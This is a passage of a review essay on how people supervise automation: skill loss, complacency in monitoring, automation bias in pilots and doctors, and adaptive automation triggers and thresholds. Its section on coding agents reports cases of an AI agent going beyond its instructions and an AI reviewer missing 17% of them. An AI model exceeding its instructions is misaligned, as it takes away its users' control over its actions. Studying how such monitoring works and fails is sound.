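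The two experiments suggest that much depends on what people do with the time that automation frees, and research on driving supports this. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (De Winter and colleagues, 2014) concluded that drivers' situation awareness deteriorates under automation if they take up other tasks. It also found that awareness can be better than in manual driving if drivers have a reason to keep watching the road, probably because they no longer have to steer and brake. Bainbridge had already cited a similar finding, that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when the abnormality lay in the flying conditions, which the autopilot was presumably dealing with, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency.

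Designers could try to keep people's attention by leaving them part of the work. In *Enhancing pilot-autopilot collaboration in cruising operations through task allocation*, Yiu, Li and colleagues (2025) had 24 cadet pilots make three cruise flights in an Airbus A320 simulator: one fully automated, one with only the automatic engine thrust control (auto-thrust) switched off, and one by hand. The cadets reacted significantly faster with auto-thrust off than under full automation, and recordings of their brain activity indicated more concentration and less drowsiness. Their workload also rose, though not significantly, but a study of 24 people could miss a real increase.

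The cadets' results concern alertness over a few flights. They don't show whether pilots keep their manual skills over the years, and reacting quickly is only the first step in handling a failure. Still, the change was small and cheap, and the cadets could keep using the autopilot.

### Whether professionals show the same trade-off

All but four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students as participants. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that the results carry over to professionals in complex workplaces. In their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they examined the other four. In one, military personnel worked outside their own expertise, and more automation made their routine performance worse. A second experiment with military personnel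 showed no effect on routine performance or situation awareness, and one with air traffic controllers showed no effects at all. Only the experiment with airline pilots showed the expected improvement in routine performance.

That last experiment supports the trade-off more than its entry in the meta-analysis suggests. According to Manzey and colleagues, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, the pilots did worse than pilots with no aid, and the drop was larger with the aid that recommended actions. The meta-analysis leaves this result out of its figure for manual performance after failure because that figure counts only complete breakdowns.

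In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four studies from nuclear control room simulators. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track, and experts examined 17 probable cases, but the expected decline in performance did not appear. In a 1998 study, they tried to calculate how automated each of six realistic scenarios was, but could justify almost any answer depending on the formula. They began to suspect that "degree of automation" doesn't correspond to anything definite in a real control room.

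The other two studies, both from 2002, tested computerised procedures, which guide operators through a task or carry out some of its steps automatically. In one, more automation made routine work more efficient and had no effect on workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures. According to one of the two studies, though, most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews.

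*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) became the centre of the dispute. It reported that licensed crews in a full-scale simulator had better situation awareness with more automation, although they had been predicted to have worse. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear either.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect. Their most important objection was that the computerised procedure system itself kept working. The crews were using it to test the plant's pressure relief system, and the "failure" was a valve that did not close. A working aid that helps people manage faults may well help more when it is more automated.

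They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews, the study could easily have missed a real difference in performance, and it did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance during failures. Finally, operators reported more problems with being out of the loop when there was more automation. These ratings agreed with the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given them little weight.

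Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and maintained their sceptical conclusion. They returned to the question of what counts as a failure in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), using three aviation safety events to argue that researchers have defined it too narrowly.

They have a point about the definition. The flight computer in the Cali accident, for example, was still working when it turned the aircraft towards the wrong beacon, so an experimenter who counts only sudden breakdowns would leave that accident out. But a broader definition does not make the nuclear experiment a good test of Bainbridge's argument. Her argument is about operators who have to take over from the automation, and these crews still had theirs. The experiment is better evidence that professionals can manage a stuck valve with a working aid than that they could manage without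 one.

Studies of students doing simplified tasks provide reasonable support for the trade-off, but its size among professionals is unknown. The pilots' trouble with wrong advice and the nuclear operators' own ratings both suggest that experience does not eliminate it. Unlike the students, professionals have crewmates, years of practice and regular simulator training, any of which could reduce the drop in performance when automation fails.

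### Cases the rules do not cover

Operators whose skills are fresh and who understand what the system is doing may still face an event that nobody planned for. Bainbridge thought written procedures were inadequate for unfamiliar events because they can't cover every possibility and someone has to fill the gaps. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them "to provide intelligence".

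Automation has the same gaps and tends to fail more abruptly when it reaches them. Engineers call automation brittle when it works well in the conditions it was designed for but needs human help outside them. De Winter and colleagues repeat an example from Fitts's 1951 report. When a telephone exchange was overloaded, human operators still connected most calls, whereas automatic dialling systems had been known to break down completely.

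Automation can also hide the early signs of such an event. If a tank springs a slow leak, an automatic controller will open the inlet a little further to keep the level steady. The gauge looks normal until the inlet is fully open and the level starts to fall, by which time the leak may be serious. An operator filling the tank by hand would probably notice it needed more and more water. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor themselves for unusual activity and to fail obviously. Fitts-style lists count gradual decline as a human strength, but in a machine it makes failure harder to catch.

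Training helps less with unexpected faults than with fading skill, because trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. For example, trainers can present rare faults that the trainees do not know about, so that the trainees practise reasoning from what they can see.

Experiments have the same limitation. To score people's responses, researchers must know the right answer, so they must choose the fault in advance. The space capsule had nine possible malfunctions, all known to the experimenters, and the nuclear crews faced a stuck valve. Such experiments can show how well people cope with a fault that surprises them, but not with one that would also have surprised the designers. The evidence on faults of that second kind comes mainly from accidents and near misses. These are a poor basis for comparison,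 because investigators look closely at the flights and shifts that went wrong and seldom at those where somebody improvised successfully.

O'Hara and Higgins want to keep operators to handle unforeseen events, but whether operators can do so depends partly on how much time they have. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not hurried, but are less effective under time pressure. Designers may therefore preserve more adaptive capacity by giving operators ten minutes instead of ten seconds, through wider margins or a machine that holds the process steady, than by handing back a few routine tasks.

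## Do people stop checking automation that usually works?

Extra time helps only an operator who notices that something is wrong. The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had more than a day to notice a navigation fault. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 1997 report on the grounding, the cable to the satellite navigation antenna came loose within an hour of departure. The receiver began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind or current, and the autopilot steered by those estimates. An alarm sounded for about a second, and small letters on the receiver's screen showed the change. About 34 hours later, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

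The officers still plotted the ship's position regularly, but they took it from the faulty receiver and did not compare it with a separate radio navigation system on the bridge. When a buoy showed up on the radar roughly where they expected one, the chief officer wrongly assumed it was the right buoy. The Board blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automation, their training and the design of the bridge equipment.

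One grounding can't show whether the automation made these officers less watchful than they would have been without it. Experiments can make that comparison.

### Watching gauges while doing something else

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reported the first experiment to show such an effect clearly. The better-known account, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), added a second experiment, bringing the total to 40 participants.

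In the first experiment, 24 adults used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. They manually kept a target centred and managed fuel while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges moved away from its normal position. The computer usually detected the fault, turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared itself.

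Everyone completed twelve ten-minute blocks over four sessions. For some participants the computer's reliability was constant, and it caught either 14 of the 16 faults in each block (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, gives these levels as 88% and 52%, but the second figure doesn't match the original count. For the other participants, reliability alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. In the last two blocks the computer detected no faults.

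The researchers expected constant reliability to cause trouble because of a theory by the psychologist Ellen Langer. She argued that people who repeatedly encounter a device in the same circumstances form a fixed view of it early on and stop questioning it. A computer whose reliability kept changing would make them less likely to settle on a view.

As predicted, participants detected more of the computer's failures when its reliability varied (82%) than when it was constant (33%). The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. When the computer broke down completely, the constant-reliability group began to catch more faults, but still fewer than the other group.

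Whether the constant reliability was high or low made no significant difference, so the 33% is an average across both levels. This is surprising, because the less reliable computer missed a fault about every 86 seconds, and attentive people should have learned quickly that they had to check it. But the experiment had only 24 people in total, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

Parts of the design may have made people perform worse than they would in a real control room. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the tracking and the fuel, but also warned them that the computer would miss some faults, which participants had to catch. When a participant overlooked a fault, the pointer went back to normal with no message or penalty, so people could miss most of the computer's failures without learning that it was unreliable. These features cannot explain the gap between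 33% and 82%, because both groups worked under the same conditions, but they are a reason not to expect professionals to miss two thirds of failures.

When watching the gauges was their only task, participants detected nearly all the failures, and the computer's reliability no longer affected how many they caught. They could evidently see the faults but missed them when they had other work to do.

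### Rare failures and professional controllers

An autopilot that failed several times in ten minutes would not stay in service long, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had 36 students monitor a computer that failed only once per session. The students were more likely to miss the failure if they also had to do the tracking and fuel tasks, and in that condition they missed it more often when it came late in the session than when it came early. Using a single failure made the experiment more realistic but less precise, because each session showed only whether the student caught that one failure.

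Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers on simulated traffic under a proposed system called Free Flight, in which pilots would share responsibility for choosing their routes. A computer aid warned of conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close to each other. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower workload than without it. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than controllers working by hand. Eye tracking linked the misses to fewer looks at the radar display, which showed the conflict whether or not the aid gave a warning.

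The controllers' results weaken the objection that only students behave this way. Professionals with years of practice at spotting conflicts also benefited from a good aid and missed a conflict when it failed. The finding about misses rests on a single conflict, however, so it can't show how often controllers would miss conflicts over months of real work.

People don't always check a machine less when it is more reliable. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants supervised three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They spread their attention fairly evenly across the three, and their detection of failures hardly depended on which display had failed. As in the earlier experiments, they did worse when their workload was high. They overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often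 as its false alarms. A false alarm draws attention, while a miss leaves the screen looking normal, as the green "OK" light did in the 1992 report.

### How many faults nobody catches

A low detection rate sounds alarming, but a person can miss only what the machine has missed first. If r is the machine's reliability and d is the proportion of its misses that the person detects, then

share of faults that nobody handles = (1 − r) × (1 − d)

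The value of d has to be measured on faults the machine actually misses. A designer who measures how well people detect faults by hand, and assumes they will be as alert with a machine's help, will get the wrong answer. In the 1993 study, people who did all three tasks by hand missed nearly 30% of the faults. The formula can be used to compare this result with the other conditions.

| Arrangement | Faults the machine misses | Share of these that people detect | Faults nobody handles |
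|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone, with other tasks | All | About 70% | Nearly 30% |
| Constant 87.5% reliability | 12.5% | 33% | 8% |
| Constant 56.25% reliability | 43.75% | 33% | 29% |
| Reliability alternating between the two | 28% on average | 82% | 5% |
| 87.5% reliability with nobody watching | 12.5% | None | 12.5% |

With the more reliable computer, about 8% of faults went unhandled. If people had watched as carefully as they did when working by hand, the figure would have been about 4%, so complacency roughly doubled the number. Yet people without the computer left more than three times as many faults unhandled as people with it. Complacency can therefore do harm even when the automation makes the system safer overall.

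This conclusion holds even if the 33% detection rate doesn't apply exactly to the people with the more reliable computer. If they had detected none of the faults it missed, only 12.5% of faults would have gone unhandled, still well below 30%. The result for the less reliable computer depends much more on the detection rate. At 33%, that computer made almost no difference to the number of unhandled faults, and if people had checked any less, they would have been better off without it.

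The computer whose reliability alternated was considerably worse on average than the one that caught 87.5% of faults, yet fewer faults went unhandled with it because the people were more alert. Parasuraman and colleagues also reported in 1992 that the person and computer together did better when reliability varied, especially after the computer broke down. Adaptive automation is partly an attempt to produce the same alertness by returning work to the operator, since no responsible designer would make a machine less reliable to keep its operator alert.

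The last row of the table bears on the case for full automation, because removing the inattentive supervisor would raise the share of unhandled faults from 8% to 12.5%. Even a complacent person caught a third of the faults the computer missed. Whether catching those faults justifies the supervisor's salary depends on how much harm each fault does and what else the supervisor could be doing.

The formula treats all faults as equally serious. If a machine handles routine faults well but misses the dangerous ones, the 8% could contain most of the harm. The formula also describes a machine that is mostly working. After a complete breakdown, r is zero and the unhandled share is 1 − d, so a low detection rate matters far more than it did the day before. The 1992 report warned that complacency could limit performance after such a breakdown even if the automation had been at least 99% reliable.

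### Where attention goes

The usual explanation is that operators have limited attention and direct it where it seems needed. A joystick task needs constant correction, and neglect shows within seconds. Checking a gauge that a computer already monitors rarely reveals a problem, so over time people look at it less, or look without taking in what they see. This account explains why participants with no other tasks caught nearly everything, why a higher workload made detection worse, and why the controllers who missed a conflict had looked less at their radar.

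Moving the gauges into people's line of sight should therefore help if the only problem is where they look. In *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (1997), Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman put the automated task in the centre of the screen, but participants still missed failures when reliability was constant. Attention therefore involves more than where the eyes point, so when researchers study complacency, eye tracking can show that someone never looked at a gauge, but not whether someone who did look was thinking about it.

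What people say about a machine is a poor guide to how much they check it, even though trust seems an obvious reason to check less. In an experiment for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, participants thought that a computer aid notified them of about 81% of events when it actually notified them of 94%. They underrated the aid, yet missed far more of the events it overlooked than people who had no aid. Trust may affect checking in ways that a questionnaire doesn't pick up, or people may stop checking because they are busy. In either case, a company whose operators say in a survey that they are sceptical of their automation shouldn't conclude that they are watching it closely.

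In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton instead propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is little to do. On their theory, automation harms performance by leaving people with too little work, so they have less attention available when they suddenly need it.

If competing tasks are the problem, an operator who has nothing to do but watch should do well, but if low workload is the problem, that operator should do badly. The single-task result from 1993 favours the competing-tasks theory, but the sessions lasted only half an hour and contained frequent faults. Operators on a night shift in a quiet control room might do badly, as Fitts and his co-authors feared when they wrote about people falling asleep on long watches. Each theory may be right about different jobs. If so, designers who gave operators more to do would help on the night shift but make things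 worse in a busy cockpit.

### Is it complacency or good sense?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor design may be at fault (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). They also held that missed signals don't prove that a person checked too little. Someone with several things to watch can't look at all of them constantly, and should look least at those that rarely go wrong. Even a person who divides their time perfectly will miss a fault that appears and disappears while they are looking elsewhere.

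The 1992 experiment can illustrate their point. A missed fault stayed visible for ten seconds. Suppose one glance is enough to spot it and a participant glances at the gauges at regular intervals. A participant who looks every 30 seconds would catch about a third of the faults, and one who looks every 12 seconds would catch a little over 80%. The "complacent" group's 33% detection rate could therefore come from people who checked twice a minute throughout, which most people would not call negligent.

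Checking more often may also have been a poor use of time. With the more reliable computer, participants had only two faults to find in ten minutes. Glancing every 12 seconds instead of every 30 would have meant 30 extra glances to catch, on average, one more fault. A participant whom the researchers had told to concentrate on the joystick could reasonably decide against the extra glances.

With the less reliable computer, though, the same 30 glances would have caught three or four more faults, but those participants apparently did not check much more. People in the alternating condition did catch more faults, and their tracking and fuel management were not significantly worse. The others could probably have checked better too without doing much worse on those tasks. A small experiment might have missed a modest decline, but the result still makes it harder to argue that the 33% was the best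 use of their attention.

Judging whether people check automation too rarely requires a standard for how often they should check it. Bagheri and Jamieson built one in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, which rates the efficiency of each way of dividing attention in a multi-task flight simulation. In their model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. When they applied it to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others but became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which should get worse as people grow used to the automation.

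Their data can also support a milder version of the complacency claim, since the people with the most dependable automation monitored less efficiently than the rest, even if they were improving. Any verdict on complacency also depends on the costs in the model. In the simple calculation above, a glance is worth more when the computer is less reliable, but in their model reliability doesn't affect the best strategy.

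In a more general criticism, *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that researchers treat as a scientific explanation. They complained that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things that researchers can measure. For example, it is circular to say that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency and then cite the missed warning as evidence of complacency. They also argued that no evidence could prove such a model wrong, and that people extend it to situations it was never meant to cover.

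A British study of accidents and near misses among railway track workers, described by Aerossurance, illustrates their last complaint. Its most common classification was "complacency and over familiarity", which applied to 75% of cases. In one near miss, a team had walked back along an open line safely before lunch and assumed they could do it again afterwards. They had no automation to monitor. The word "complacency" covers both their decision to take a known risk and a pilot's failure to notice a gauge, although the remedies would have little in common.

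The criticism also applies to older definitions. The coding manual for NASA's database of aviation incidents defined complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", a state of mind that an investigator can only guess at afterwards. In 1992 Parasuraman and his co-authors conceded that the term was poorly defined.

Their experiment holds up better because it doesn't rely on anybody's state of mind. It tested the prediction that detection would be worse with constant than with varying reliability, and the results could have shown otherwise. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) made the idea more specific with a computer model, a network of simple units. The model reproduces the basic effect, as well as the effects of varying reliability, task complexity and returning control to the operator from time to time, without containing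 anything like self-satisfaction. It could still be wrong about how people work, but researchers can test it on new results.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), defending the three related ideas in the title. They argued that researchers can measure each idea through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and that many experiments support all three.

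Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to rely less on inferred states of mind and to study the characteristics of performance. Their approach is compatible with the finding that people detect fewer failures under certain conditions, but it treats "complacency" as just a name for that finding. The word becomes misleading when an investigator offers it as the cause of an accident. For the *Royal Majesty*, knowing that the officers were complacent is less useful than knowing that they did not check the receiver against an independent source, and that the receiver displayed its change of mode in small letters.

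### Following bad advice

A machine that gives advice can mislead people even when they are paying attention to it. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. Commission errors are the more distinctive sign of automation bias because the person takes a wrong action, whereas omission errors overlap with complacency.

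Skitka, in *Automation*, compared the two in the NASA experiment with the underrated aid. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering a red zone or the aircraft passing a marker on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka told the students who used it that it could fail but that the other instruments were always right.

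The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups faced the same events, so the aid must have made the difference. Its users also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the instruments in front of them were correct. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for the others. Their accuracy was about 13 percentage points higher on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about 52 points lower on the 12 that it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would have stopped helping once it was wrong about roughly one event in five. Whether an aid's benefit outweighs automation bias therefore depends heavily on how often the aid is wrong. The students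 might have been more careful with a worse aid, but the experiments on monitoring suggest that designers shouldn't count on it.

Users of the aid did not find the work easier or track the target better, so there is little sign that they ignored the instruments to concentrate on something else. Skitka considered two explanations for the commission errors. People may not look at other information once the machine has told them what to do, or they may see it and give it too little weight. A display that puts the conflicting evidence next to the advice would help in the first case but not in the second.

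A colleague is not a reliable safeguard either. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that pairs of people made omission and commission errors about as often as individuals did. Training that specifically described automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Perhaps people can learn to question an instruction in front of them, but nothing reminds them to check when the automation gives no alert.

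### Doctors with faulty AI advice

Doctors now receive advice from AI systems that are usually right, which is when these errors occur. Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. The experts' estimates improved overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct initial judgement. Time pressure did not make this more common, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

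Each expert had already given a correct answer, so lack of knowledge can't explain the changes behind the 7% figure. The figure may understate the problem in a hospital, where a doctor who sees the machine's answer first may never form an independent judgement.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI, to two groups. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The first group received sound recommendations, but for the second group the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

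If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Bad advice lowered trained doctors' scores, but no group worked without a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have done better unaided. It also doesn't show what happens at realistic error rates. Doctors would soon stop using a chatbot that was wrong in half of all cases, while one that was wrong in one case in a hundred would do less harm in total but give them less reason to check each answer.

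Both trials measure automation bias, but not complacency in the narrower sense of failing to monitor, because the doctors were given an answer and a specific case to judge. The Polish colonoscopy study measured neither bias nor complacency. Its doctors were working without the software when their detection rate fell, so it shows at most a change of habit.

### People who supervise coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents have a job much closer to that of the people watching the gauges. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer. Users can approve its actions one at a time or let it proceed without asking, and they can interrupt it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more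 than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work in response to one message), compared with 5% for newer users.

Experienced users rely more on automatic approval, which on its own would suggest complacency, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Instead of approving every command, they may now watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. They may also give the agent longer and harder tasks, which offer more occasions to interrupt. And people who found the agent unreliable may have given up before they became experienced, leaving a group with good reason to trust it. The figures show a change of habit but don't measure whether users now miss more of the agent's mistakes.

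Approval rates have the same limitation. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Users may have stopped reading the requests, or at least 93% of the requests may have been harmless. A permission request is a kind of alarm, and if dangerous actions are rare, almost every request is a false alarm. A careful user and a careless user could then have nearly the same approval rate and differ only on the few dangerous requests.

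To measure complacency here, researchers would have to know which actions were harmful and count how many of them users let through, as Parasuraman and his co-authors did with faults they had planted. Anthropic published such a count for a second AI model that it had introduced to review the agent's actions in place of the user. In a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, this reviewer missed 17%. Without the same count for users, nobody can tell whether replacing users with the AI reviewer made the agent's work safer or less safe.

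## What triggers a change of control, and who should decide it?

Giving a task back to operators from time to time might keep them checking it, but somebody or something has to decide when. If the machine decides, as in adaptive automation, it needs a rule for detecting when the operator has too much or too little to do.

### The control loop

The machine applies its rule in a loop. It measures something about the operator, the tasks or the surroundings, estimates from this how busy the operator is, and moves a task if the estimate has crossed a threshold. The move changes how busy the operator is, and therefore the next measurement, so the system works rather like a thermostat. According to Inagaki, Rouse proposed in 1977 that such a loop could hold workload near an optimal level from moment to moment.

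In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report dated November 2025, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues describe a loop they built into the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. They used a computer model of how much simultaneous tasks interfere with each other to give a workload score to each of the battery's 192 possible combinations of demands. During a session, the software looks up the score for the current combination. Because it has the session's script, it can also calculate the score five seconds ahead. When the score rises above an upper threshold, the software picks the task whose automation would reduce workload the most. When the score drops below a lower threshold, it picks a task to give back to the operator.

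The Army researchers used a script, which a real cockpit doesn't have, to avoid the estimating step. They consider it infeasible at present to turn raw bodily signals into reliable decisions about automation. The signals are noisy and differ between people, and a model that works for one operator or setting often fails in another.

### What can set off a change

Designers can choose among several triggers, each with its own weakness.

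| Trigger | What it detects | How soon it acts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event | A defined event, such as an engine fire | As soon as sensors register the event | Takes no account of how busy this operator is |
| Task performance | Errors or slow responses | After performance has dropped | Misses people who are coping, but only just |
| Task load | The number and difficulty of current tasks | In advance, if the demands are predictable | Assumes an average operator |
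| Physiological signals | Changes in heart rate, pupil size or brain activity | Possibly before errors appear | Reacts to noise and to unrelated causes |
| Operator command | A request from the operator | When the operator finds time to ask | Overloaded or tired people may not ask |
| Combination | Two or more of the above | Depends on the rule for combining them | Is harder for the operator to predict |

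Critical events are the easiest trigger to build, because designers only have to define the event and make the system detect it. Inagaki describes how the US Navy's Aegis ship-defence system has different modes for responding to an attack. In one mode, the system prepares the weapon automatically, but a person must press the fire button. In another, for attacks that leave people too little time to act, the system also fires automatically.

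An event can also give work back to the operator. O'Hara and Higgins describe an automatic system for running General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor that returns to manual operation when it detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor. Bainbridge warned about this kind of handover. The designers of a smaller reactor at NuScale Power planned to help operators when a reactor shut down by having the control system silence its alarms and rearrange the main display to show information relevant to the cause.

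Task performance is a more direct sign that a person needs help, but it comes late. People under pressure often protect their main task by neglecting less important ones, so a designer can detect trouble sooner by monitoring the less important tasks. Inagaki cites an experiment by Kaber and Riley (1999) in which a decline on a secondary task triggered help early, and this benefited the main task. Performance is a poor trigger for supervisors, though, because they may have nothing to do for hours. If they stop checking the automation, there is no drop in performance to measure until it fails.

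Using task load as the trigger avoids that delay, as the Army's software shows. But the same demands can overwhelm one operator and leave another with spare capacity, so an algorithm designed for the average operator will suit neither of them.

Physiological signals reflect the individual operator and can be measured continuously, even when a supervisor is only watching. But their cause can be hard to identify. Pupils, for example, widen with mental effort but also respond to light, so the Army researchers had to record separate resting measurements for a brighter and a darker version of their display. Operators may also object to wearing sensors throughout their shifts.

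Letting operators trigger the change requires no sensors, and operators may have information that the machine lacks. O'Hara and Higgins give the example of an operator who lowers the level of automation because a piece of equipment is about to return from maintenance. The adaptive systems they found in nuclear plant designs mostly relied on operators' commands, and O'Hara and Higgins did not expect other triggers to become common soon.

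O'Hara and Higgins also report the view of Parasuraman and others that combining triggers makes a system less vulnerable to the errors of any one of them. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose an operator is overloaded in 1 of every 100 periods, and two triggers with independent errors each detect 90% of the overloaded periods and fire falsely in 5% of the rest.

| Rule | Overloads detected | False alarms in normal periods | Changes made for a real overload |
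|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Both must fire | 81% | 0.25% | 77% |
| Either may fire | 99% | 9.75% | 9% |

If the system requires both triggers, most changes of control are justified, but it misses 19 overloads in 100 instead of 10. The gain will be smaller if the two signals' errors are related. For example, a sudden noise may both raise the heart rate and widen the pupils, so the second signal adds little to the first.

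### Rapid switching

A good estimate can still produce a bad system if it hovers around the threshold. Suppose a machine measures workload every ten seconds on a scale from 0 to 100 and gets the readings 60, 72, 69, 71, 68, 55 and 48. The table shows who has the task after each reading under three different rules.

| Rule | 60 | 72 | 69 | 71 | 68 | 55 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine takes the task above 70, returns it below 70 | Person | Machine | Person | Machine | Person | Person | Person |
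| Machine takes the task above 70, returns it below 50 | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Single threshold of 70, but each allocation lasts at least 30 seconds | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person | Person | Person |

With a single threshold, the task switches between the person and the automation four times in half a minute, although workload hardly changes. Separate thresholds for taking and returning the task reduce this to two switches. Engineers call the gap between the thresholds hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to stop a boiler from constantly turning on and off.

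Because of the gap, the task stays where it is while workload is between 50 and 70, so operators can't tell from their current workload whether they or the machine should be doing it. They have to remember or look. If workload settles at 55 after a busy spell, the machine keeps the task indefinitely. The system then behaves like fixed automation, with the same risk that the operator stops checking it.

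A minimum holding time, as in the last row, also reduces the number of changes to two, and it returns the task to the operator sooner. But it makes the machine slow to correct a mistake. An operator who became overloaded just after getting the task back would have to wait up to 30 seconds for help, so a sensible design would let emergencies override the holding time. Designers could also average several readings, but the average of the last three first exceeds 70 at the fourth reading, so this would delay the machine's help by 20 seconds.

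Experiments give only rough guidance on how long an allocation should last. Inagaki reports that Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched a tracking task between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. Glenn and others (1994) found that short cycles did not harm flight management and sped up reactions on a tactical task. The right length probably depends on how long a person needs to resume the task. A person can resume centring a target within a second or two, but needs longer to resume control of a dozen aircraft because they must first learn where each one is.

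### Comparing the operator's choice with the machine's

In air traffic control research, an allocation is explicit when the controller decides it and implicit when the machine does. This distinction leaves open whether either works better than a fixed allocation.

Rouse gave the main argument for letting the machine decide. People most need help when they have the least attention to spare for asking, and a person with enough time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably manage without one. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues likewise warn in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (2024) that choosing the level of automation gives an overloaded pilot one more task.

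The main argument against letting the machine decide is that people may not notice what it has changed. In 1994 an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse during a test flight in which the crew simulated an engine failure shortly after take-off. The autopilot had just switched into a mode for levelling off, which the pilots did not realise. The autopilot kept raising the nose to achieve a rate of climb that it had calculated with both engines at full power. By the time the captain disconnected it, the nose was more than 30 degrees up and he could not recover. The autopilot had changed its own mode rather than transferring control to or from the pilots, but an adaptive system would routinely make such changes.

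Early experiments summarised by Inagaki supported both letting the operator decide and letting the computer decide. Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) found that people managed resources more efficiently when they could choose whether to automate a tracking task. Hilburn and others (1993) found a slight disadvantage when the computer switched the automation on. But Harris and others (1994) found that letting the computer decide could be better when workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly. They had found the year before that tired people were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to. A system that automates tasks only when the operator asks may therefore fail during the night shifts and sudden emergencies it was designed for.

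Kidwell and colleagues (2012) compared the two arrangements with people supervising several simulated unmanned vehicles. When participants set the level of automation themselves, they performed better and were more confident in their decisions than when the system adjusted it according to their performance. They also had a higher workload, which fits Rouse's point that asking for help takes effort.

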